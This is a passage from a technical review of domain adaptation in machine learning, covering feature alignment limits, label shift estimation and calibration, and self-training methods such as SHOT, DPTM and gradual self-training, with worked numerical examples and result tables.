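They gave an example with inputs in a square centered on the origin. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half in both domains, so covariate shift holds. The source inputs occupy the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target inputs occupy the upper right and lower left. The feature extractor can keep only one of the two coordinates. Either coordinate has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the source labels perfectly, because every source input on the left is also in the upper half. A classifier trained on the vertical coordinate makes no target errors, but one trained on the horizontal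 coordinate gets every target input wrong, because the target inputs on the left are in the lower half.

A feature extractor usually maps many different inputs to the same features. The label probability given those features is an average over all the inputs that share them, weighted by how often each input occurs in the domain. So the label probabilities given the features can differ between domains, even if the label probabilities given the original inputs are identical. This can't happen when the extractor is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the features. But an invertible extractor can't create overlap between domains that had none. Making the domains overlap more requires discarding information, and without target labels a developer can't check whether that information mattered.

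Johansson and colleagues showed that the target error is at most the sum of a reweighted source error, a penalty for target features that are rare in the source, and a term for the extra information lost on the target. Only the first two terms can be estimated from the developer's data. The bound requires the source to cover the target, but the two distributions don't have to be equal. They also constructed two cases in which the MMD was larger when the source covered the target completely than when it left part of the target uncovered, so training to reduce MMD would have penalized the easier problem more.

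DANN's failures in the digit experiments seem to come from the classifier learned from source labels, which did not fit the target features, rather than from lost information. Keeping DANN's features and retraining only the final classifier on target labels brought accuracy close to that of a network trained entirely on target labels, so the features still separated the digits.

### Conditional and weighted alignment

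CDAN tries to address mismatched classes by comparing the domains class by class, but it uses predicted classes, and *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that conditioning on them adds nothing in an idealized case. Both domains share one label classifier, so the prediction is a function of the features. A domain classifier of unlimited capacity could compute the prediction from the features, which makes CDAN's objective equal to DANN's. In the counterexample of Zhao and colleagues, the features match perfectly, so the features paired with their predictions also match, and a classifier that gets every target input wrong still satisfies CDAN's objective. CDAN's higher scores on Office-Home must therefore come from how real, limited networks train, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

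Weighted alignment corrects for differences in class frequencies before comparing the domains. It weights each source example by the target frequency of its class divided by the source frequency. In the tumor example, normal patches get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and tumor patches get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source is then 90% normal, like the target, and perfect alignment no longer forces any errors. However, the developer has to estimate the target class frequencies from unlabeled data. If the estimate is 30% tumor when the truth is 10%, a classifier with no source errors and perfectly aligned features will still be wrong on at least 20% of the target. Correct weights would not help with the counterexample, where the class frequencies are already equal.

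### How much is left to gain with better networks

Published scores make it seem clearer than it is which method is best. For *UDA-Bench*, Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker (2024) switched off adaptation in the published code of several methods and found that the source-only accuracies differed, although they should have been the same. The programs used different classifier layers, image alterations and test procedures. Kalluri and colleagues then reimplemented the methods in one framework with the same initialization, batch size and learning algorithm. They kept each method's published settings, which its developers may have tuned on target labels, and tested on target images that were not used for adaptation.

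They then varied the backbone, the pre-trained network that supplies the features. The five backbones had between 22 and 30 million parameters and were pre-trained on the same data. On DomainNet's transfer from real photographs to clip art, the best adaptation method improved on the source-only model by about nine percentage points (20% in relative terms) with ResNet-50, but by only about four points (7%) with Swin, a newer transformer network. Swin without adaptation reached 55.5%, above the 54.5% of the best adapted ResNet-50. The ranking of methods also changed, and CDAN, one of the older methods, came first with Swin and two other newer backbones.

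With 25% of the unlabeled target images, the methods came within about 1% of the accuracy they reached on this transfer with all of them. Using all of the labeled source data instead of half raised target accuracy by up to 10%. Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict with the theory, in which error falls as the unlabeled sample grows, but the two may be compatible. A larger sample makes the estimate of the divergence more accurate, but once that estimate has settled, more images can't reduce λ. In their experiments, the domain classifier's accuracy also leveled off at about a quarter of the data.

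Whether adaptation helped at all depended on the kind of shift. These are the target accuracies, in percent, of four published methods with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on a million ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Photographs to clip art | Bird photographs to drawings | Places in the USA to places in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 41.5 | 50.2 | 34.6 |
| ToAlign | 49.3 | 62.8 | 30.4 |
| MemSAC | 50.8 | 62.9 | 33.0 |
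| MDD | 42.4 | 59.8 | 30.8 |
| DALN | 47.6 | 61.5 | 26.9 |

All four methods helped when the style of the pictures changed and hurt when the geography changed. Pre-training on a million pictures of places instead of ImageNet raised the unadapted model to 42.0% on the geographic transfer, and the adapted models again scored lower. Tuning might have helped some of them. But continents differ in their buildings and landscapes, not only in picture style, so making their features indistinguishable may remove information the classifier needs.

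There is less evidence from larger models. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on top of frozen language models to tell positive from negative text. They used labeled consumer reviews as the source and measured macro F1, an average over the classes that equals 1 for perfect classification. On movie reviews, no combination of DANN, MMD and a third loss improved on the unadapted network. On financial news, DANN and MMD together raised the score from 0.31 to 0.64 with a general model of 0.6 billion parameters. With FinBERT, a smaller model already trained on financial text, DANN lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.80.

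The pattern is plausible, since alignment can do more harm to a model that already represents financial language well. But the financial test had only 93 examples, and most of the figures come from single runs. The large gain is also measured from an unadapted score of 0.31, which is lower than the 0.38 that always answering "positive" would get.

Pre-training has weakened the case for adversarial methods in vision too. *PAS* (2026) describes a 2022 comparison in which the best pre-training, with no target data, beat the best adaptation methods. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (October 2026) reported that its adversarial method did best when the network was trained from scratch, but a standard vision transformer with pre-trained weights scored higher in the tests with one source domain.

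Large pre-trained networks can still gain a lot from unlabeled target data without making source and target features indistinguishable. *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025) adapted DINOv2, an image model pre-trained without labels, from video-game street scenes to real ones. The task was to assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian, scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions. The version with 334 million parameters scored 71.8 without adaptation, 79.8 with it and 85.0 when trained on target labels, so adaptation closed about 60% of the gap. The method learns mainly from pseudo-labels. It also keeps the network's features close to those of the original DINOv2 in both domains, but does not push the two domains' features toward each other.

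*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) likewise trains a smaller network to reproduce the features of a frozen DINOv2 on source and target images. Because DINOv2 is frozen, the network can't reduce the loss by mapping target inputs to arbitrary source features, as happens in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample. The approach depends on DINOv2 already giving objects of the same class similar features in both domains.

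## What can be corrected when only the class frequencies change?

Weighted alignment requires an estimate of the class frequencies in the target domain. Under label shift, a developer can calculate it from how often the classifier mistakes each class for another on source data and how often it predicts each class on target data. The developer can also use this estimate to correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining.

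Suppose half the people in the source data have a disease. A classifier returns a positive result for 90% of the sick (its sensitivity) and 20% of the healthy (its false-positive rate). At a new clinic, 34% of people get a positive result. Under label shift, the sick at the clinic resemble the sick in the source data, and likewise for the healthy, so both rates still hold. If p is the share of people at the clinic who are sick, then

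0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34

which gives p = 0.2. So 20% of people there are sick, and 16 of every 34 positive results are false.

The individual probabilities need correcting too. Suppose the classifier gives someone a 0.7 probability of being sick, which was correct when half the people were sick. Sick people are now 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as common as before, and healthy people are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.4 gives 0.28, and multiplying 0.3 by 1.6 gives 0.48. Dividing by their sum, so that the two probabilities add up to one, gives a 0.28/0.76, or about 0.37, probability of being sick. The most likely answer changes from sick to healthy, as it does for anyone whose source probability was between 0.5 and 0.8.

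### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, worked this out for any number of classes. Let ŷ be the predicted class. The classifier computes ŷ from the input alone, and p(x | y) is the same in both domains, so p(ŷ | y) must be the same too. Adding up over the true classes gives

p_T(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) p_T(y) = Σ p_S(ŷ, y) w(y), with w(y) = p_T(y) / p_S(y)

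The left side is the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class ŷ. The joint frequencies p_S(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, which a developer measures on labeled source data held out from training. Writing μ for the list of prediction shares, the equations become μ = Cw, and the solution is

w = C⁻¹ μ

In the example, 45% of source cases are sick with a positive result, 10% are healthy with a positive result, 5% are sick with a negative result and 40% are healthy with a negative result. At the clinic, 34% of predictions are positive and 66% are negative. Solving for w gives the weights used above, 0.4 for sick cases and 1.6 for healthy ones.

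Besides label shift, the method requires every target class to occur in the source, and C to be invertible. If C is not invertible, different class frequencies can produce the same prediction counts, as when the classifier returns a positive result for 20% of both the sick and the healthy. The classifier can otherwise be inaccurate or biased, because C already contains its errors.

A poor classifier makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 people at the clinic, the share of positive results has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, 0.9 − 0.2, gives a standard error of about 2 points for p. With a sensitivity of 0.55 and a false-positive rate of 0.45, it would be about 16 points. The general error bound of Lipton and colleagues likewise gets smaller as either sample grows, and larger as C gets closer to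 not being invertible. The solution can also give rare classes negative weights, which they set to zero. If the classifier never predicts some rare class, they suggest averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its predictions, or merging classes.

Lipton and colleagues retrained the classifier with the estimated weights, but Byrd and Lipton found that retraining with such weights has little lasting effect on deep networks. Correcting the probabilities directly, as in the step from 0.7 to 0.37, avoids that problem. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a version of the estimator in 1966.

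### Estimating frequencies from probabilities

Counting positive results treats a person with a probability of 0.55 the same as one with 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, used the probabilities themselves, in an alternating procedure:

1. Take the source class frequencies as the current estimate.
2. Correct the probabilities of every target input using the current estimate.
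3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs to get a new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example's source data, 82% of people with a positive result and 11% of those with a negative result are sick. Using these as the probabilities at the clinic gives an average of 0.34 × 0.82 + 0.66 × 0.11 = 0.35. Correcting the two probabilities for a prevalence of 35% lowers the average to 0.28, and the next two rounds give 0.25 and 0.23. The estimate settles at 0.20, the same answer as before.

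This is expectation-maximization, a standard statistical algorithm, and each round makes the observed target data more probable under the estimate. Saerens and colleagues warned that it might stop at an estimate that was only locally best. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, later proved that the likelihood is concave, so this cannot happen.

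Saerens and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then reduced one class to 20% of the test data. Their procedure estimated that class's share at 21.4% on average, and the confusion matrix method estimated 24.2%. Correcting with either estimate raised accuracy from 90.3% to about 92%. On a diabetes dataset with the same change in frequencies, the estimates were 24.8% and 31.3%. Accuracy there rose from 67.4% to 76.3% with their procedure and to 74.4% with the confusion matrix. Correcting with the true frequencies gave 78.3%.

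Correcting for a shift in class frequencies can do slight harm when they haven't changed, so one proposal is to test for a shift first. The test compares how probable the target data are under the old and new frequencies. On the artificial data, it detected a shift in all ten runs at each of eight changed frequencies, and in none of the runs where the classes remained equally common.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

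A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that 70% of the people it gives a 0.7 probability of being sick are sick. Neural networks are often overconfident. Suppose the classifier in the example gave everyone with a positive result a probability of 0.99, and everyone else 0.01. The alternating procedure would then count nearly every positive result as correct and estimate that about 34% of people are sick. Black-box shift estimation would still give 20%, because it uses measured error rates.

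Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrated the network on held-out source data before running the procedure. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw class scores by one number. This reduces overconfidence but can leave some classes with too much probability on average, so they also added an adjustable offset for each class. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated weights in their CIFAR-10 tests with severe shifts, which used 8,000 held-out source images and 8,000 target images. The black-box column is for the version that averages probabilities.

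| Calibration | Alternating procedure | Black-box shift estimation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Temperature scaling with class offsets | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

The alternating procedure had nearly nine times the error of black-box estimation without calibration, but only about a fifth of that method's error when calibrated with the class offsets. Calibration had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which rose 5.3 percentage points over no correction without it and 5.8 with the offsets. The difference was larger in a test on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, where the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%. Accuracy improved by 1.6 points without calibration and 3.7 with the offsets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a variant of black-box estimation that pulls the weights toward 1 had a lower error than the alternating procedure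 when the shift was mild and the samples were large.

They also changed the first step of the procedure, replacing the actual source class frequencies with the classifier's average probabilities on held-out source data. If the two differ, using the actual frequencies will make the procedure report a shift even when there is none.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why the calibrated procedure does better. Both methods look for the weights that make a summary of the source data match the same summary of the target data. The counting version of black-box estimation keeps only the predicted class of each input, while the alternating procedure keeps all the probabilities. To test whether the extra information or the likelihood calculation made the difference, Garg and colleagues ran the likelihood method on predicted classes alone, with probabilities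 taken from the confusion matrix. Its error was then about the same as that of black-box estimation, as in the clinic example, where both methods gave 20%. With full calibrated probabilities, the squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift, so the advantage comes from the extra information in the probabilities.

The likelihood method provably converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix (computed from probabilities) is invertible. One part of the method's error shrinks as the target sample grows, but another is proportional to the miscalibration, so collecting more target data can't make up for poor calibration. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang (2026) reported a method that consistently beat the alternating procedure on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 under several types of calibration.

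### When the frequencies keep changing

All these estimates assume that the class frequencies change once and then stay fixed. But the share of patients with flu rises and falls with the season. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a single unlabeled input gives an estimate that is correct on average. In the clinic example, a positive result gives p = (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14, and a negative result gives p = (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. Neither is a possible prevalence, but if 34% of results are positive, the estimates average 0.2.

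The same method estimates the error rate without labels. The classifier is wrong about 10% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so at the clinic, where 20% of patients are sick, its error is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 18%. Under label shift, only the class frequencies in this sum can change, and each new input provides an estimate of them. Wu and colleagues used these estimates to update the correction by gradient descent after every input. They proved that if the error is a convex function of the correction, the average error after T inputs exceeds that of the best fixed correction by at most a constant multiple of 1/√T. The convexity assumption was approximately true in their experiments.

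Averaging the most recent single-input estimates is simpler, but it requires choosing how many to include. A longer window makes the estimate less noisy but less up to date. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a stream of 100,000 images that alternated between 55% dogs and 55% cats. The table gives the error in percent for three periods of alternation, measured in images. The best fixed correction, included as a benchmark, requires knowing the class frequencies of the whole stream.

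| Method | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Period 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.63 | 11.62 | 11.63 |
| Best fixed correction | 10.25 | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Average of last 100 | 12.15 | 8.85 | 8.46 |
| Average of last 1,000 | 10.25 | 11.16 | 7.84 |
| Average of last 10,000 | 10.26 | 10.26 | 10.83 |
| Gradient descent | 10.24 | 10.21 | 10.05 |

A window much shorter than the period worked very well, but one as long as the period did worse than a fixed correction, and in one case worse than no correction. When the images switch from dogs to cats, a window that long still contains only estimates from the dog phase. Gradient descent was safe at every period but gained little from following the changes.

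Tracking changes in class frequencies was at best barely better than using a fixed correction on one real data stream. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to sort computer science papers into 23 subject categories, with the papers in order of submission, and tested it on the latest 58,437. The error was 27.21% without correction, 25.56% with the best fixed correction and 25.52% with a correction updated by gradient descent. Estimating the frequencies from the shortest window of recent papers raised the error to 30.14%.

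A fixed correction is a weak standard when the class frequencies change a lot, so later research compares each method with the best classifier at every step. The difference in total loss is called dynamic regret. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) combines several online learners to avoid choosing one speed of adaptation in advance, and its guarantee depends on how much the frequencies change. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, fitted a curve to noisy estimates of the changing frequencies. Their method achieves the best possible rate of dynamic regret without requiring the amount of drift as an input, and it often raised accuracy by 1 to 3%.

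*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) starts from a probability distribution over possible class frequencies and offers batch and streaming versions. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) applies the alternating procedure to a stream of images classified by CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Neither method changes the trained model, so a bad estimate can harm the corrected predictions but not the model.

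### When the classes also look different

The label shift assumption rarely holds exactly. During the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive tests changed along with treatment, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. In the clinic example, suppose 20% of people are sick but the false-positive rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. Then 42% of results are positive, and the original equation gives a prevalence of 31% instead of 20%.

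Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by weighting the source inputs with the estimated weights and comparing them with the target inputs. A large mismatch means something besides the class frequencies has changed. But the comparison must use more than the predicted classes. With only positive and negative results, every positive rate between 20% and 90% fits some prevalence exactly, so a rate in that range can't show that the assumption is wrong.

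In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods under what they call relaxed label shift, where the class frequencies change freely and the appearance of each class changes too. They took 56 pairs of source and target domains that already differed in appearance, drawn from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. They then used random sampling to change the target class frequencies by varying amounts, which produced 560 pairs in all. They trained more than 30,000 models, choosing the settings without target labels.

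Most methods beat the source-only model when the class frequencies changed little or not at all. Under the most severe shifts, all the popular methods did worse than that model except Noisy Student, which repeatedly trains a new network on the pseudo-labels of the previous one. So the harm that Zhao and colleagues had shown for feature alignment also affects self-training and test-time methods.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method. During training, they balanced the classes in the source data and drew equal numbers of target inputs from each predicted class. After training, they estimated the target class frequencies and corrected the final probabilities, as in the step from 0.7 to 0.37. Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the frequencies stayed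 the same. Correcting the probabilities lowered accuracy slightly for a few methods, including Tent, when there was little or no shift.

With both corrections, FixMatch did best on images. It trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same label as its confident prediction for the original. A version of CDAN did best on tabular data. On text, the source-only model with corrected probabilities did best, so adaptation added nothing beyond the correction for class frequencies. Methods designed for this mixed case, including weighted versions of DANN and CDAN, often did worse than the source-only model under severe shifts.

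These results are encouraging for a correction with no guarantee outside exact label shift. However, the frequency changes were simulated, and Garg and colleagues found that the quality of the estimates depended on how the classes' appearance had changed. No existing theory describes this dependence. In some applications, true labels arrive later, for example when a diagnosis is confirmed. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives a test that checks a proposed correction against these labels as they arrive. The developer can look at the result after every label and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate above the chosen limit.

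## Can a model learn a new domain from its own guesses?

The corrections for label shift leave the network itself alone, so they can't do much when the new hospital's patches look different. Self-training does change the network, and the only target labels it uses are the network's own predictions. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Predict a class for every target input.
2. Discard the least confident predictions, for example the bottom 10%.
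3. Train the network on the remaining inputs, using its predictions as their labels.
4. Go back to step 1 with the retrained network.

Sagawa and colleagues found that self-training lowered accuracy on the tumor task, while Englert and Dubbelman closed most of the gap on street scenes with a method that learns mainly from pseudo-labels. A small example shows how both can happen.

Suppose a network reduces each patch to one number and labels every patch above 0 as tumor. At the source hospitals, normal patches have values spread evenly from −3 to −1, and tumor patches have values from 1 to 3. Both classes are equally common. Retraining averages the values of the patches with each pseudo-label and moves the threshold to the midpoint between the two averages.

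At the new hospital, a stronger stain raises every value by 1.5. Normal patches now run from −1.5 to 0.5, so a quarter of them get the wrong label. These errors are all close to the threshold, so keeping only patches at least 1 away from it removes them. The remaining normal patches average −1.25 and the tumor patches average 3.5, which moves the threshold to about 1.1. The network then classifies every patch correctly.

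If the stain raises every value by 4 instead, normal patches run from 1 to 3 and tumor patches from 5 to 7. The network labels all of them as tumor, and all of them pass the confidence filter. The two clusters are still clearly separated, but no patch is labeled "normal", so retraining only makes the network more confident that everything is tumor. In this failure, which researchers call confirmation bias, the network trains on its own errors and each round strengthens them.

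The filter can cause the failure. With a shift of 2.5, three quarters of the normal patches get the wrong label. The filter discards every correctly labeled normal patch and keeps a third of the mislabeled ones. Without the filter, two rounds of retraining move the threshold to 1.3 and then to 2.3, which separates the classes perfectly.

### Why retraining changes the predictions

Training a network on its own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, can often leave its predicted classes unchanged, as Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) showed in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. If the pseudo-labels are the full predicted probabilities, the current network already has the lowest possible loss. If they are hard labels, which treat the most probable class as certain, the network can lower its loss by scaling up its weights, which makes it more confident without changing the class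 it predicts for any input.

Regularization restricts the network, for example by capping the size of its weights, so that it can become more confident only by moving its decision boundary away from the data. Kumar and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that gradually rotate. Accuracy was 83.8% with hard labels and regularization, 45.8% without regularization, and 44.1% with probabilities as labels. In ordinary training, regularization matters less as the amount of data grows, but here it still raised accuracy from 55.1% to 87.4% with 20,000 images per step.

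### How neighbors correct a wrong label

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that self-training can remove errors if each class is well connected. The analysis covers methods that also train the network for consistency, which means giving the same prediction for an input and altered copies of it. FixMatch, which did best on images in the tests by Garg and colleagues, is one such method.

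Two inputs are neighbors if some altered copy of one nearly coincides with some altered copy of the other. For a set V of inputs from class i, let N(V) be V together with all its neighbors, and let Pᵢ be the distribution of that class. The class has expansion factor c if

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c Pᵢ(V), 1) for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a

Every small part of the class has a neighborhood at least c times as large as itself, so no part is isolated from the rest. The classes must also be separate, so μ should be small, where μ is the share of inputs whose true label differs from that of some point very close to one of their altered copies.

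Suppose 10% of tumor patches have the pseudo-label "normal", and c is 6. Those patches and their neighbors make up at least 60% of the tumor patches, so at least 50% are neighbors with the correct label. A consistent classifier must give the mislabeled patches and their neighbors the same answer. Answering "normal" would contradict the pseudo-labels of at least 50% of the tumor patches, while answering "tumor" would contradict only those of the mislabeled 10%. The correct answer therefore fits the pseudo-labels better, even though nobody has marked which of them are wrong.

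Wei and colleagues turned this argument into a bound on the new classifier's error:

ε_new ≤ 2/(c − 1) × ε_pseudo + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

Here ε_pseudo is the error rate of the pseudo-labels. The theorem requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and that c is greater than 3. The value of c is also capped at 1/ā, where ā is the fraction of wrong labels in the worst class. With 10% wrong labels and c = 6, the new error is at most 4% plus 2.4μ. Wei and colleagues showed that classes that form round Gaussian clusters can reach an expansion factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class.

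The condition on wrong labels must hold for each class separately. A source model that is wrong on only 5% of inputs may still be wrong on every input of a rare class, and then the theorem does not apply. In the example with a shift of 4, every normal patch had the wrong label.

Wei and colleagues also showed that, without pseudo-labels, a classifier can recover the classes by making consistent predictions and using every label often enough, although this doesn't determine which class is which. The result holds if sets of up to half a class expand by any factor above 1 and the classes are well enough separated.

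This kind of expansion is difficult to check in real data because the images in any finite sample are too far apart to be neighbors, although the full distribution may connect them. Wei and colleagues therefore searched the images that BigGAN, an image generator, could produce. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbors that were much closer than the nearest of 100,000 generated training images. That makes the assumption plausible for generated photographs, but a developer with slides from a new hospital would need a good generator for those slides to repeat the test. Stronger alterations enlarge the neighborhoods and so raise c, but they also raise μ if they can make a normal patch look like a tumor.

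### Self-training without the source data

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, by Jian Liang, Dapeng Hu and Jiashi Feng, introduced SHOT, which applies self-training to source-free adaptation and became its standard example. Sending the trained model instead of the source images can save a lot of bandwidth. For the VisDA task, the images take up 7.9 gigabytes and the model 173 megabytes.

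SHOT splits the network into a feature extractor and a final classifier. It freezes the classifier and trains only the feature extractor on the target inputs. The frozen classifier still contains information about where the features of each source class lay, so the target features have to move into those regions. To get them there, SHOT minimizes

L = average of H(p(x)) − H(average of p(x))

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities for input x and H is the prediction entropy. The first term rewards confident predictions for single inputs, and the second rewards diverse predictions over the whole target set. If the network gives one patch a 0.9 probability of tumor and another 0.1, the average entropy is 0.325. The average prediction is an even split with entropy 0.693, so L is −0.368. If both patches get 0.9 for tumor, L is 0. The second term therefore works against collapse, the state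 in which the model assigns nearly all inputs to one or a few classes.

Confidence and diversity can still put an input in the wrong class. With five classes and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, training for confidence tends to raise the 0.4, even if the second class is correct. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels that take the other target inputs into account:

1. For each class, average the features of all target inputs, weighted by their predicted probability for that class. The result is the class centroid.
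2. Give each input the label of the nearest centroid.
3. Recompute the centroids from the new labels, and assign the labels again.
4. Train the feature extractor on these labels along with L, and update the labels after each pass over the data.

The threshold example above used the same idea, since its two averages were centroids. Liang, Hu and Feng also tested the parts separately. The table gives accuracy in percent.

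| Training signal on target data | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| None (source-only model) | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary pseudo-labels | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Centroid pseudo-labels | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Confidence | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Confidence and diversity | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Confidence, diversity and centroid pseudo-labels | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, training for confidence alone was worse than not adapting, and adding the diversity term turned that loss into a gain of ten points. But this term also favors predicting every class equally often. If 90% of the target patches are normal, a classifier that is correct and certain about every patch has L = −0.325. One that is equally certain but mislabels 40% of the patches as tumor, giving an even split, has a lower L of −0.693. SHOT's objective can therefore introduce errors under label shift, for much the same reason as feature alignment can.

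SHOT's 71.8% on Office-Home was above the previous best of 67.6%, which came from a method that used the source data. Part of this lead came from better source training. SHOT's source model, trained with extra normalization and softened labels, scored 60.2% before adaptation, while the plain ResNet-50 in the same comparison scored 46.1%.

Most later methods were designed to produce more accurate pseudo-labels. The survey by Liang and colleagues describes several that average the predictions of an input's nearest neighbors in feature space. Others train on complementary labels, which name a class that the input does not belong to. With 65 classes, if the pseudo-label is wrong and the method excludes one of the other 64 classes at random, it will be right to exclude that class 63 times out of 64. But ruling out one class gives little information about which of the rest is right.

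### Help from other pre-trained models

The largest recent gains in source-free adaptation have come from adding a second pre-trained model. In *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared their method, DPTM, with 21 others. DPTM had the highest average accuracy on each of the four benchmarks. The table gives some of the results in percent. All use a ResNet-50, except those for VisDA, which use a ResNet-101. DomainNet-126 is a version of DomainNet with 126 classes.

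| Method | Outside model | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | None | 62.2 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| SHOT (2020) | None | 71.9 | 82.7 | 68.1 |
| TPDS (2024) | None | 73.5 | 87.6 | 67.1 |
| DIFO (2024) | CLIP | 79.4 | 88.6 | 76.7 |
| ProDe (2025) | CLIP | 81.1 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| DPTM (2025) | Stable Diffusion | 91.2 | 97.6 | 85.2 |

In the four years after SHOT, methods that used no outside model improved accuracy on Office-Home by less than two points. DIFO and ProDe gained much more by using predictions from CLIP, which can recognize many everyday objects without the source model.

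DPTM uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. It accepts a pseudo-label only if the prediction entropy is at most 0.01, which for two classes means a probability of about 99.9%. It doesn't guess labels for the remaining images. It assigns them to classes in rotation, regardless of what they show, and uses Stable Diffusion to turn each one into an example of its assigned class. The new image keeps the coarse patterns of color and light from the target image, but Stable Diffusion generates the finer detail. DPTM then trains the network on the accepted and generated images together and repeats the process ten times. Accuracy on Office-Home rose from 62.2% to 72.3% after the first round, 82.8% after the third and 91.2% after the tenth.

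These results are impressive, but they don't show that a model can learn this much from its own predictions, because Stable Diffusion had already learned what an alarm clock looks like in many styles from a huge collection of captioned images. Stable Diffusion would presumably help less with tissue from a rare cancer. DPTM is also sensitive to its entropy threshold. Lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced the Office-Home average from 91.2% to 80.7%, and a developer without target labels would not see the drop.

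### Adapting in small steps

In the threshold example, self-training failed when the stain raised every value by 4. Suppose the stain had strengthened over several months, and the hospital had kept patches from when the shift was 2. Half the normal patches from that time are still below the original threshold. Two rounds of retraining on the intermediate patches, without the filter, move the threshold to about 1.2 and then to 2. The final domain is then only 2 away, and two more rounds move the threshold to 4, midway between the clusters. This method is called gradual self-training, and it needs no labels for the intermediate patches.

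Kumar and colleagues tested it on photographs of American high school seniors, with gender as the label. The source was 2,000 photographs from 1905 to 1935, the intermediate data was 14,000 from 1935 to 1969, and the target was 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. A second test used digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees as the source, digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees as the target, and digits at angles in between as the intermediate data. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the network could not link rotated copies of the same image. A third test used artificial data from two Gaussian classes that changed over time. The table gives target accuracy in percent.

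| Method | Gaussian classes | Rotating digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The third and fourth rows used the same unlabeled images, so most of the gain on the digits came from the order of the images. The improvement on the portraits was smaller, and the final accuracy was still well below the 98% the source model reached on photographs from its own period.

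The inputs themselves have to change gradually. Kumar and colleagues also built intermediate domains by mixing source and target digits, with 5% of the digits at the target angle in the first domain, 10% in the second and so on. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with direct self-training. The proportions changed only slightly from one domain to the next, but every digit at the target angle was still more than 50 degrees away from any digit the network could classify.

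### Why errors compound

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers linear classifiers whose weights have length at most R. It measures errors with the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer with an output of at least 1. For correct answers closer to the boundary, it falls in between. Suppose that, within each class, no input has to move farther than ρ to turn one domain into the next, that ρ is less than 1/R, and that the class frequencies stay the same. After one step of self-training on n unlabeled inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

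L_new ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × L_old + α\* + (4BR + √(2 log(2/δ)))/√n

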